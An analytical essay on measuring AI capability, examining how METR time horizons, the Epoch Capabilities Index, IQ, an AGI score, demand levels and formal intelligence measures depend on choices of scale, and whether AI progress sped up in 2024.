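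The argument also holds without Opus 4.6. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214, so in minutes the step between them was 60 times as large as all progress up to GPT-4. No plausible measurement error would change that conclusion. Each doubling adds as many minutes as all earlier progress, so anyone who says that AI capability is proportional to the horizon, and that the horizon doubles every four months, must accept that AI progresses as much every four months as in its entire history before then.

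This is hard to believe about intelligence, but easier to believe about usefulness to someone who wants to delegate whole projects, since a system that can finish a 12-hour job may do work that several 5-hour systems could not. The logarithm also has consequences that such a person would reject. It makes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2 seconds to 3.5 minutes, or 6.7 doublings) slightly larger than the progress from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (6.5 doublings), though hardly anyone would pay for help with tasks that take two seconds.

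### The case for minutes

The best argument for counting in minutes is that employers pay for work by the hour. A system that can do a ten-hour job can save ten times as much in wages as it would on a one-hour job at the same hourly rate. The unit also existed long before anyone charted AI progress, so nobody chose it to make the curve exponential. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Lizka Vaintrob also considers it one of the more natural units.

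The half-life in Ord's title suggests another reason. Suppose a system has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Doubling its horizon then means halving its risk per minute, so minutes measure how far a system gets before it fails, much as images per mistake did for image recognition. This model is too simple, though, because it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth.

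It is also hard to treat the minutes as an amount of anything but time. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR requires a long task to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. That is sensible, but it means that the difficulty of a two-hour task isn't simply the difficulty of two one-hour tasks added together.

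Time horizons are also less closely tied to pay than they appear. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that many of the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations in its November tests, its staff judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that, from June to October, the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. So a tenfold longer horizon on METR's tasks doesn't establish a tenfold saving of office labour.

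### Forecasts with ever-shorter doublings

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin notes. Its forecasts allow for each doubling to take less time than the last. The table shows how much this matters for a system that starts with a 16-hour horizon and takes four months to double it. Each later doubling takes either four months or 10% less time than the one before.

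| Horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one working year | 7 | 28 months | 21 months |
| About 130 working years | 14 | 56 months | 31 months |
| Longer than any finite task | infinitely many | never | 40 months |

One argument for the assumption is that a person with all the skills a project needs can keep working on it until it is finished. Doubling a task's length from one hour to two may add several required skills, but doubling it from six months to a year may add hardly any. If so, a system could reach an unlimited horizon with a finite improvement in skill.

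This argument is about how capability relates to the horizon, not about how fast AI improves. Suppose that the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year. If every doubling takes five points, the horizon doubles every four months forever. If the first doubling takes 5 points, the second 4.5, the third 4.05 and so on, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 points, which takes the same 40 months as in the table. The horizon is then

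h = h₀ · (1 − C/50)^(−6.6)

where h₀ is the starting horizon and C is the number of points gained since. Nothing speeds up on the ECI, and all the acceleration comes from the conversion to minutes.

A forecaster could instead keep the conversion at five points per doubling and assume that AI progress accelerates. To match the table, the ECI's growth rate would have to increase from 15 points a year during the first doubling to about 39 during the tenth. Both forecasts give the same horizon on every date, so we can't tell from the horizon alone which is right. We would have to check whether the ECI's growth also accelerates, and that would answer the question only for someone who accepts the ECI's spacing.

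There is some evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with an index of benchmarks and included unreleased models. It cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If index scores convert to time horizons at a fixed rate, a doubling of the time horizon that used to take four months would now take about two at Anthropic.

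The longer record gives less support to the idea that doubling times shrink steadily. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, then by o3, nearly 12 doublings after GPT-2, a doubling would have taken less than a third as long as at the start. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity by a finite date. The shorter doubling times METR has reported since then are consistent with either gradual shortening or a single speed-up in 2024.

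Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows how the time horizon could double more quickly without AI systems improving faster. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems, so a small improvement in ability doubled a system's horizon several times. The forecasts depend on something similar happening between months and years. But Nguyen and Fithian, whose longest tasks take about 30 hours, see no reason to assume that the relationship between time and difficulty stays the same for longer tasks. It could turn flat again, and the horizon would rise quickly, or it could become steeper, and doublings would take longer even if AI systems improved as fast as before.

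## Did AI progress speed up in 2024? One question on several scales

Both the ECI and METR's time horizon seem to show AI progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that the time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. The timing roughly fits the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successful attempts.

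We can't determine from an agreed ranking alone whether progress accelerated. But a sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one does, so the claim that progress sped up in 2024 is more likely than most to be one that everyone should accept.

### Four measures and eight curves

The most thorough test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that scores models on the accuracy of the code they submit.

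Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five allowed growth to steepen gradually, and ranged from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data only, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

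The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures, and a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. On the other three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch AI counted only the main numbered releases of three companies, and when it filled in the days between releases so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress.

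The change itself is more certain than its date. METR noted a possible speed-up in its original report, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only six systems supported that estimate. Another LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, fitted a line with one bend to the logarithm of the horizon and repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the systems. Half of the resulting dates fell between February and May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The middle estimate was April 2024, five months before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. If that is right, reasoning models can't have started the speed-up, though reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers might have. But the writer later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models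 and found that reasoning did explain the change well.

### What the logarithm does to the test

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon because this puts progress on an approximately straight line. The test therefore measures whether doublings became more frequent. Without the logarithm, it would measure whether the horizon gained more minutes per year than before, and any exponential growth would count as a speed-up, even if the horizon had doubled steadily every seven months since 2019.

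By METR's estimates, the horizon grew by about 7 minutes a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 84 minutes a month between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Progress became more than eleven times as fast in minutes, but about 1.4 times as fast in doublings. Measuring in minutes would also change the comparison between curves, because a 10% error is 72 minutes on a 12-hour horizon and about 20 seconds on GPT-4's. The newest few systems would then determine which curve fit best.

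The three indices include a similar step. Each comes from a logistic model, so a straight line means a steady rise in the log-odds of success. WeirdML shows no acceleration on that scale, but it would if Epoch AI had used the odds instead of their logarithms.

I don't think this makes the test arbitrary, because "doublings became more frequent" is a definite claim about the time horizon. It is also more interesting than "minutes were added faster", which was already true in 2020.

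### Sharp bends and gradual curves

Suppose progress on scale A is steady at speed v₁ until a certain date and steady at speed v₂ after it, and the level on that date is A*. On a relabelled scale B = φ(A), the speeds just before and just after the date are φ′(A*) · v₁ and φ′(A*) · v₂. Both contain the same local stretch, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

(φ′(A*) · v₂) / (φ′(A*) · v₁) = v₂ / v₁

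If the pace of AI progress suddenly doubles on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them. People who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential can therefore still agree on the factor by which the pace suddenly changed.

A smooth relabelling can straighten a gradual acceleration, but straightening a sharp bend requires a relabelling φ that also bends sharply at exactly A*.

Researchers can't measure the speed of AI progress at an instant, so they average it over months or years, and the averages fall between the two cases. The table compares the average speeds on either side of a bend, for an index that rises by 8 points a year before it and 15 after. With every ten points gained, the value of a point doubles in the third column, as on the exponential version of the ECI, and halves in the last column.

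| Time averaged on each side | Speed-up on the index | Points count double every ten points | Points count half every ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.9 times | 10.4 times | 0.43 times (a slowdown) |
| Six months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| One month | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| The bend itself | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |

With only a month on each side, the choice of scale would hardly matter, but the data are much too sparse for that. In figures that Epoch AI published later, the best scores of April and May 2024 differ by 1.2 points, and each has a confidence interval about six points wide.

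Fitting straight lines solves part of this problem. If progress on the ECI is linear on both sides of the break, the slopes fitted over two years are also the slopes at the break, and their ratio is the same on every smooth scale. This works only if the break is sharp, and the evidence for that is weak. Epoch AI reports that several of the steepening curves also predicted well on each measure. If one of those curves is correct, there is no break, and someone who prefers a different scale can describe the same years as steady progress. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of detecting accelerations considers only the simple case of a single breakpoint.

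Because Epoch AI's best-fitting model includes a jump, its two slopes are at different levels, and stretching the scale no longer cancels out of their ratio. In September 2024, the best reasoning model scored 136.6 on the ECI and the best non-reasoning model 132.7. Epoch AI estimates trends of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. At those two levels, the ratio becomes 3.1 on the scale where a point's value doubles every ten points, and 1.8 on the scale where it halves. The comparison is even weaker over the whole period, because the record-setting non-reasoning models run from 126 to 138 and the reasoning models from 137 to 162, so the two slopes cover almost separate parts of the scale.

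Part of the jump appears on any scale that preserves the models' ranking. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, came out ten weeks later and scored 137.6, so it ranks below the older reasoning model.

### A scale with a bend of its own

In *General capability*, Lewis argues that the scales may bend at the same point as the trend. Using the ratio of slopes would not solve this problem, because the ratio holds only on smooth scales.

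His argument starts from how people make benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, so designers keep writing new ones, choosing tasks that separate the best systems of the day. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the same rate. The ECI's statistical model can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

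Around 2024, designers produced many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are particularly good. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. When he removed the penalty that keeps the ECI's estimates from becoming extreme, the ratio rose to about two.

The ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination and allows for it, so sharper benchmarks don't create a bend by themselves. New benchmarks can create one if they also measure a different mix of skills. Suppose AI systems gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in reasoning, and neither rate changes. Benchmarks that weight the two equally show progress of 10 points a year. If designers switch to benchmarks that give reasoning 90% of the weight, measured progress rises to 14 points a year and the chart bends,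 although neither skill is improving faster than before.

Lewis finds a similar divide in METR's tasks between the easiest quarter, which are mostly single steps in software work, and the rest, which are mostly longer projects. A project succeeds only if every step does, so he expects the longer tasks to discriminate more sharply between systems. The systems' total scores do start rising faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls when we count its failures on very short tasks as successes, because the fitted curve can then follow the more discriminating tasks.

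If he is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't corroborate each other. Both would have begun to rise faster because researchers, in his words, "start[ed] giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

WeirdML offers a check on this explanation because it is a single benchmark, with no switch from older to newer tests. Its discrimination is fairly low, and it shows no acceleration. The mathematics index gives Lewis a little more support. Only one of its main components dates from before 2024, and that one discriminates 30% to 40% less sharply than the later ones. The index seems to accelerate less than the ECI. Lewis suggests this may be because the change in discrimination is smaller, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

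Epoch AI has a different explanation for WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and laboratories haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. Both explanations predict the same straight line, so we can't use WeirdML to tell which is right.

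Epoch AI and Lewis both doubt that the measured acceleration applies to AI capability in general. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and that other abilities may not have sped up. Lewis suspects that the measures shifted towards those subjects in 2024. They disagree about whether systems also began to improve faster at programming and mathematics.

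Lewis's explanation has a gap when applied to the time horizon. A system's horizon depends on how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. How sharply each task separates good systems from bad ones matters only because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a more direct reason for suspicion. The best systems crossed it between early 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons should have doubled unusually quickly in those years. But the doublings should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes, and they didn't. In the roughly one year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 719, doubling about every three months.

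Lewis says that his case is far from conclusive and amounts to affirming the consequent, the mistake of treating a theory as proved because its predictions came true. The benchmarks may really have become more discriminating while the ECI corrected for it properly. Alternatively, the difference may come from which systems were tested. Most are recent, so they score near 0% or 100% on benchmarks that are much too hard or too easy for them, and such benchmarks appear to discriminate poorly. His evidence doesn't favour his own explanation over these serious alternatives. But it does show that the instrument changed at about the same time as the trend, so the two charts can't be counted as independent evidence.

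### How to tell the two apart

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* considers the index a safer guide than the time horizon because it uses more data, and more varied data. Variety is a good reason to trust the index's ranking, but it helps less in judging whether progress sped up, because the mix of varied data can shift.

One reader of Lewis's essay asked what would settle whether the speed-up is real and proposed three tests: refit the index with other link functions, score each system only on benchmarks older than itself, and let discrimination differ between benchmarks that came before a system and those that came after. Lewis expects the speed-up to survive the first test and shrink only slightly in the second, so he wouldn't treat success as confirmation, but he would treat failure as strong evidence that the speed-up is an artefact. This favours his side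 a little too much, because a result that passes several tests it might have failed deserves more confidence. But he is right that none of the tests rules out a shift in what benchmarks measure. Another commenter replied that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with him about their limits.

A fixed set of tasks spanning the whole period would be better evidence, because the systems of 2022 and 2026 would face the same questions, testing the same mixture of skills. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* asks for a benchmark that runs from GPT-2 to the newest models, and complains that the ECI doesn't go back far enough. Epoch AI replied that its analysis uses data going back to December 2021, earlier than the public version of the index. However, Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023, which are half of the evidence for the slower pace.

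Researchers could cheaply extend WeirdML's record from before reasoning models by running more of the surviving older models on it. They could also fit a trend to METR's longer tasks alone. If that trend still bends in 2024, the transition from short to long tasks didn't cause the bend.

Even a fixed set of tasks can produce a bent scale, if its designers happened to put many tasks at one level of difficulty. Weaker systems can be used to distinguish a bend from a real change of pace, because they reach the same level later. If the ECI has a bend near 128, where the best score stood in the spring of 2024, every company's progress should appear to speed up when its systems pass 128, even if that happens a year later. If AI research really accelerated in 2024, companies at different levels should speed up at about the same time.

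Google's Gemma models, which are smaller than the leading systems, allow a rough version of this test. In Epoch AI's figures, Gemma 2 27B scored 122.4 in June 2024, Gemma 3 27B scored 130.8 in March 2025, and Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 in April 2026. Scores rose about 12 points a year between the first two models and 11 points a year between the last two, with no sign of a speed-up after 128. This is slight evidence against a bend in the scale. But the confidence intervals are five to nine points wide, and Google's real progress with these models may have slowed just enough to hide a bend.

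A proper test would need many such families of models and good estimates of the uncertainty in each gap. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model in November 2026, partly to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. All the acceleration figures above come from the earlier version.

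## Numbers fixed by definition: human percentiles and formal theories

A scale's designer can also set its spacing by definition, deciding what a point means either by comparison with people or by a formula. No experiment can refute a definition, but we can work out which steps it treats as equal and whether anyone has a reason to consider them equal.

### IQ and the bell curve

Testers originally calculated a child's intelligence quotient (IQ) by dividing the child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) recounts that this method never made sense for adults and that psychologists have abandoned it. Modern testers rank people's raw scores and give each person the number that holds the same rank on a bell curve with an average of 100. In the United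 States, the curve's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

The bell shape of IQ scores comes from the way ranks are converted into scores. If the top scorer among 10,000 people learned to solve problems that nobody else could, she would still be first, and her IQ wouldn't change. The steps from 115 to 130 and from 130 to 145 are equal only in standard deviations. Scores above 130 are about 7 times rarer than scores above 115, while scores above 145 are about 17 times rarer than scores above 130.

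One argument for the bell curve is that ability should follow it if ability is the sum of many small, independent influences, such as genes and experiences. But if the influences multiply each other, the logarithm of ability follows the bell curve instead, and the most able people are much further ahead of everyone else. The times people take on tests usually fit this second pattern.

An IQ of 200 is rarer than one in eight billion, roughly the number of people alive. If a test ranked all of them, the top scorer would get about 195. "Ten times human intelligence" would presumably be an IQ of 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above average, or one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴ on the bell curve. Nobody could check such a claim. Multiplying IQs is also meaningless, because zero on this scale is just a very low rank. Legg and Hutter note that a standard deviation of 25 is common in Europe. With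 25 instead of 15, the person who scores 160 in the table would score 200, and so be "twice as intelligent as average" under one convention but not the other.

The LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* claims that the logarithm of the effective computing power behind an AI system "maps well to IQ". Even if it does, the match can't show that the logarithm gives the true spacing between levels of intelligence, because test designers chose the spacing of IQ scores.

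Legg and Hutter reject IQ for machines because it always compares an individual with a group. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group changes whenever the technology improves. IQ also stops being informative for systems that beat everyone, because they all share the top rank however much they differ.

### From the average person to Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the everyday picture of intelligence, which has a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that the two men are almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, since all humans have nearly the same brain design. He therefore expected that AI might seem to leap from stupidity to genius as it crossed this narrow range.

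Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned this by looking at how long machines took to cross the human range in particular skills, and the blogger Scott Alexander discussed the puzzle in a 2017 essay, *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*. Chess is the clearest case. The program Mac Hack began playing in human tournaments in 1967 at an amateur level, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Crossing the human range took 30 years, longer than getting from the first chess programs to Mac Hack.

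Yudkowsky's claim compares the gap between a mouse and an average person with the gap between an average person and Einstein. A ranking can't settle it, because rankings don't give the sizes of gaps, and IQ can't either, because mice can't take IQ tests. The answer depends on what we measure. Einstein is very close to the average person in anatomy but far above them in contributions to physics, where the average person is tied with the mouse at zero. Neither measure is obviously the right one for intelligence.

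The forecast that AI will cross the human range quickly is easier to judge than the distance across that range, because the dates on which machines pass the average person and then the best person are the same on every scale that preserves the ranking. People who use different scales can therefore test the forecast together. Chess is evidence against it, though only for one skill, and the time also depends on how much money and computing power people devote to the problem. For intelligence in general, even the dates are hard to name, because a system can surpass every human at one skill while it is still worse than a child at another.

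### A score out of 100 for human-level AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deals with this unevenness by scoring ten abilities separately. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of data on human tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

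| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

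Two parts of this result don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every line, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks on every line always scores 100%.

The distances between scores do depend on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, so a tenth of the marks for speed counts as much as a tenth of the marks for reasoning. A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain comes from sight and hearing. The gain would be 70 points if only reasoning counted, and zero if only long-term memory storage counted. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the scores would be 15% and 32%, and GPT-5 would be less than a third of the way to AGI instead of more than halfway.

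Reynolds (2025) makes a related objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage earns 9 points for the two together, but Reynolds doubts that we should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Someone who considers all ten abilities indispensable could multiply the scores instead of adding them, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

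The ceiling on each of the ten marks is another choice about spacing. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that outdid every mathematician would score no higher there. That is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but it makes the total a poor basis for forecasts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart. A straight line through their totals reaches 100% in early 2029, while one through the log-odds of those totals reaches 95% in the second half of 2030 and never reaches 100%. Neither projection allows for a single invention adding all ten points for memory storage at once. The separate marks are more useful than their sum because they show what is missing.

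### Levels set by how few people succeed

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how demanding questions are on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. Each scale has a written guide with examples for levels 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above". GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

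An advantage over the ECI is that adding new systems to the comparison doesn't change existing scores. The spacing between levels is based on how many people could answer questions at each level. For knowledge, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study, and Zhou and colleagues noticed from education statistics that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. They adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales, so each level up means that a tenth as many people could answer.

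IQ also converts human ranks into numbers, but with different spacing. For each level, the table shows the IQ that is as rare as success at that level.

| Demand level | People who succeed | Equally rare IQ | Gain in IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 119.2 | |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 134.9 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 146.4 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 155.8 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 1 in 100,000 | 164.0 | 8.2 |

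An AI system that climbed one level a year would be making steady progress on the demand scale and slowing down in IQ points.

Zhou and colleagues go further and call their scales ratio scales, with a true zero at "no demand", which would mean a question at level 6 has twice the demand of one at level 3. The human anchor doesn't support this. Under their rule, everyone succeeds at level 1, so the rarity of success doesn't justify putting zero one level lower. If we start counting at the level where everyone succeeds, levels 3 and 6 become 2 and 5, and the ratio is 2.5.

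They also explain doubling by saying that the log-odds of a correct answer halve when the level doubles, which is not generally true on an ordinary logistic curve. The log-odds on such a curve are proportional to the system's ability minus the level. For a system with an ability of 4.3, going from level 2 to level 4 cuts the log-odds from 2.3 units to 0.3.

A better argument for a ratio scale with its zero at level 1 is that the demands of a task's independent parts add up as lengths do. If one person in 100 can do each of two independent parts, one in 10,000 can do both. Each part is two levels above the new zero, and the whole task is four. But the parts of real tasks are seldom independent, since people who can do one difficult thing are more likely to be able to do another.

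Human rarity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If twice as many people learned enough chemistry to answer a certain question, the question's level would fall by 0.3. The scales have no upper limit, but human rarity can anchor them only up to a point, because level 11 means one person in ten billion and fewer people than that exist. Above that point, a designer needs another reason to call two steps equal.

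### Reward in every computable environment

A formal theory could avoid the human anchor altogether. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula takes "wide" literally:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or anything else a computer can simulate. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays within this limit. K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

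The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI gets the maximum score, but it is an ideal agent that no computer could run, since it would have to consider every possible environment.

The score also has a definite meaning as the reward an agent could expect if its environment were drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely to be drawn. So an agent with twice the score can expect twice the reward. But few people care about this particular way of drawing environments, and the probabilities depend on two choices.

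One choice is the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose there are only two environments, E and F. Agent P earns 0.9 in E and 0.1 in F, while agent Q earns 0.2 in E and 0.8 in F.

| Reference machine and weights | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| E takes 3 bits and F takes 5, each bit halves the weight | 0.116 | 0.050 |
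| E takes 5 bits and F takes 3, each bit halves the weight | 0.041 | 0.106 |
| E takes 3 bits and F takes 5, each bit quarters the weight | 0.0142 | 0.0039 |

The second machine reverses the order. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can happen, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and reasonably simple machines. They also say that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine. Hibbard (2011) shows in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless we restrict the choice of machine. Hutter later concluded, in a paper with Jan Leike, that the measure is entirely subjective.

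The other choice is how quickly the weights fall. In the third row P still leads, by a factor of 3.6 instead of 2.3. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decision making in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Even if the principle is accepted, it only supports giving simpler environments more weight, not halving the weight with each additional bit. Legg and Hutter find halving natural because a bit has two possible values.

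Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical test this way is "not straightforward".

### Prediction games and the limits of real numbers

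Hibbard's own measure replaces the lottery with a contest. In each round, a *predictor* and an *evader*, both computer programs, choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor wins if, from some round onwards, it matches every time.

Evaders that can compute for longer are harder to predict, so Hibbard sorts them by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. The limit for level m is the fastest growth among the first m functions in a standard list of mathematical functions. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it defeats every evader within that level's limit.

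The score therefore depends on the list. Suppose one predictor can defeat all evaders whose computing time stays below n² in round n, a second can manage n³, and a third can manage 2ⁿ. If the list is n, n², n³, 2ⁿ, they score 2, 3 and 4. Inserting n^2.1, n^2.2 and so on up to n^2.9 changes the scores to 2, 12 and 13, which widens the gap between the first two predictors from 1 to 10. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate the scores in general. No program can even tell, for every pair of predictors, whether one scores higher than the other.

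In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) keep the principle that better predictors defeat evaders with faster-growing computing times, but call Hibbard's way of numbering the growth rates "somewhat arbitrary" and try others. One option is to sort predictors into nested classes without numbers, as computer scientists do with algorithms. Another is to use the infinite *ordinal numbers*, which continue counting after all the whole numbers and are unrelated to ordinal scales. The first is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2, ω² and ω³. On one standard list of growth rates, n³ corresponds to ω³. On another, which climbs much faster, level 2 already outgrows n³. A predictor that could defeat every evader below n³, but no broader class, would score ω³ on the first list and 1 on the second.

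They turn to such numbers because they doubt that the real numbers, the ordinary ones on a number line, are sufficient. Suppose we could give every growth rate a real number, with faster growth always scoring higher and no upper limit on the scores. Then for every whole number n there would be a function fₙ with a score above n. Now define a new function:

g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n)

Eventually, g outgrows every function on the list, so its score must be higher than every whole number. No real number is that high, so the scale can't exist.

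Alexander and Hibbard suggest, more tentatively, that the same might be true of intelligence. There might be an endless series of AI systems, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another system more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly" means at least one point, that other system's score would have to be infinite.

This argument depends on the spacing between scores, not just their order. We could give the systems in the series scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and give the last system a score of 1. The order would be correct and every score would be an ordinary fraction. We would lose only the rule that a significant improvement is always worth at least a point. Georg Cantor proved that fractions can represent any ranking of things that can be put in a numbered list, and all possible computer programs can be put in such a list. So the real numbers are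 enough to rank AI systems, though they may not be if we also keep that rule, which the argument doesn't justify.

A similar problem may affect Legg and Hutter's measure. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a version in which certain agents all score zero even though some of them, in a sense, outperform others. Ordinary numbers lose part of the ranking in this version, though modifying the measure removes the paradox.

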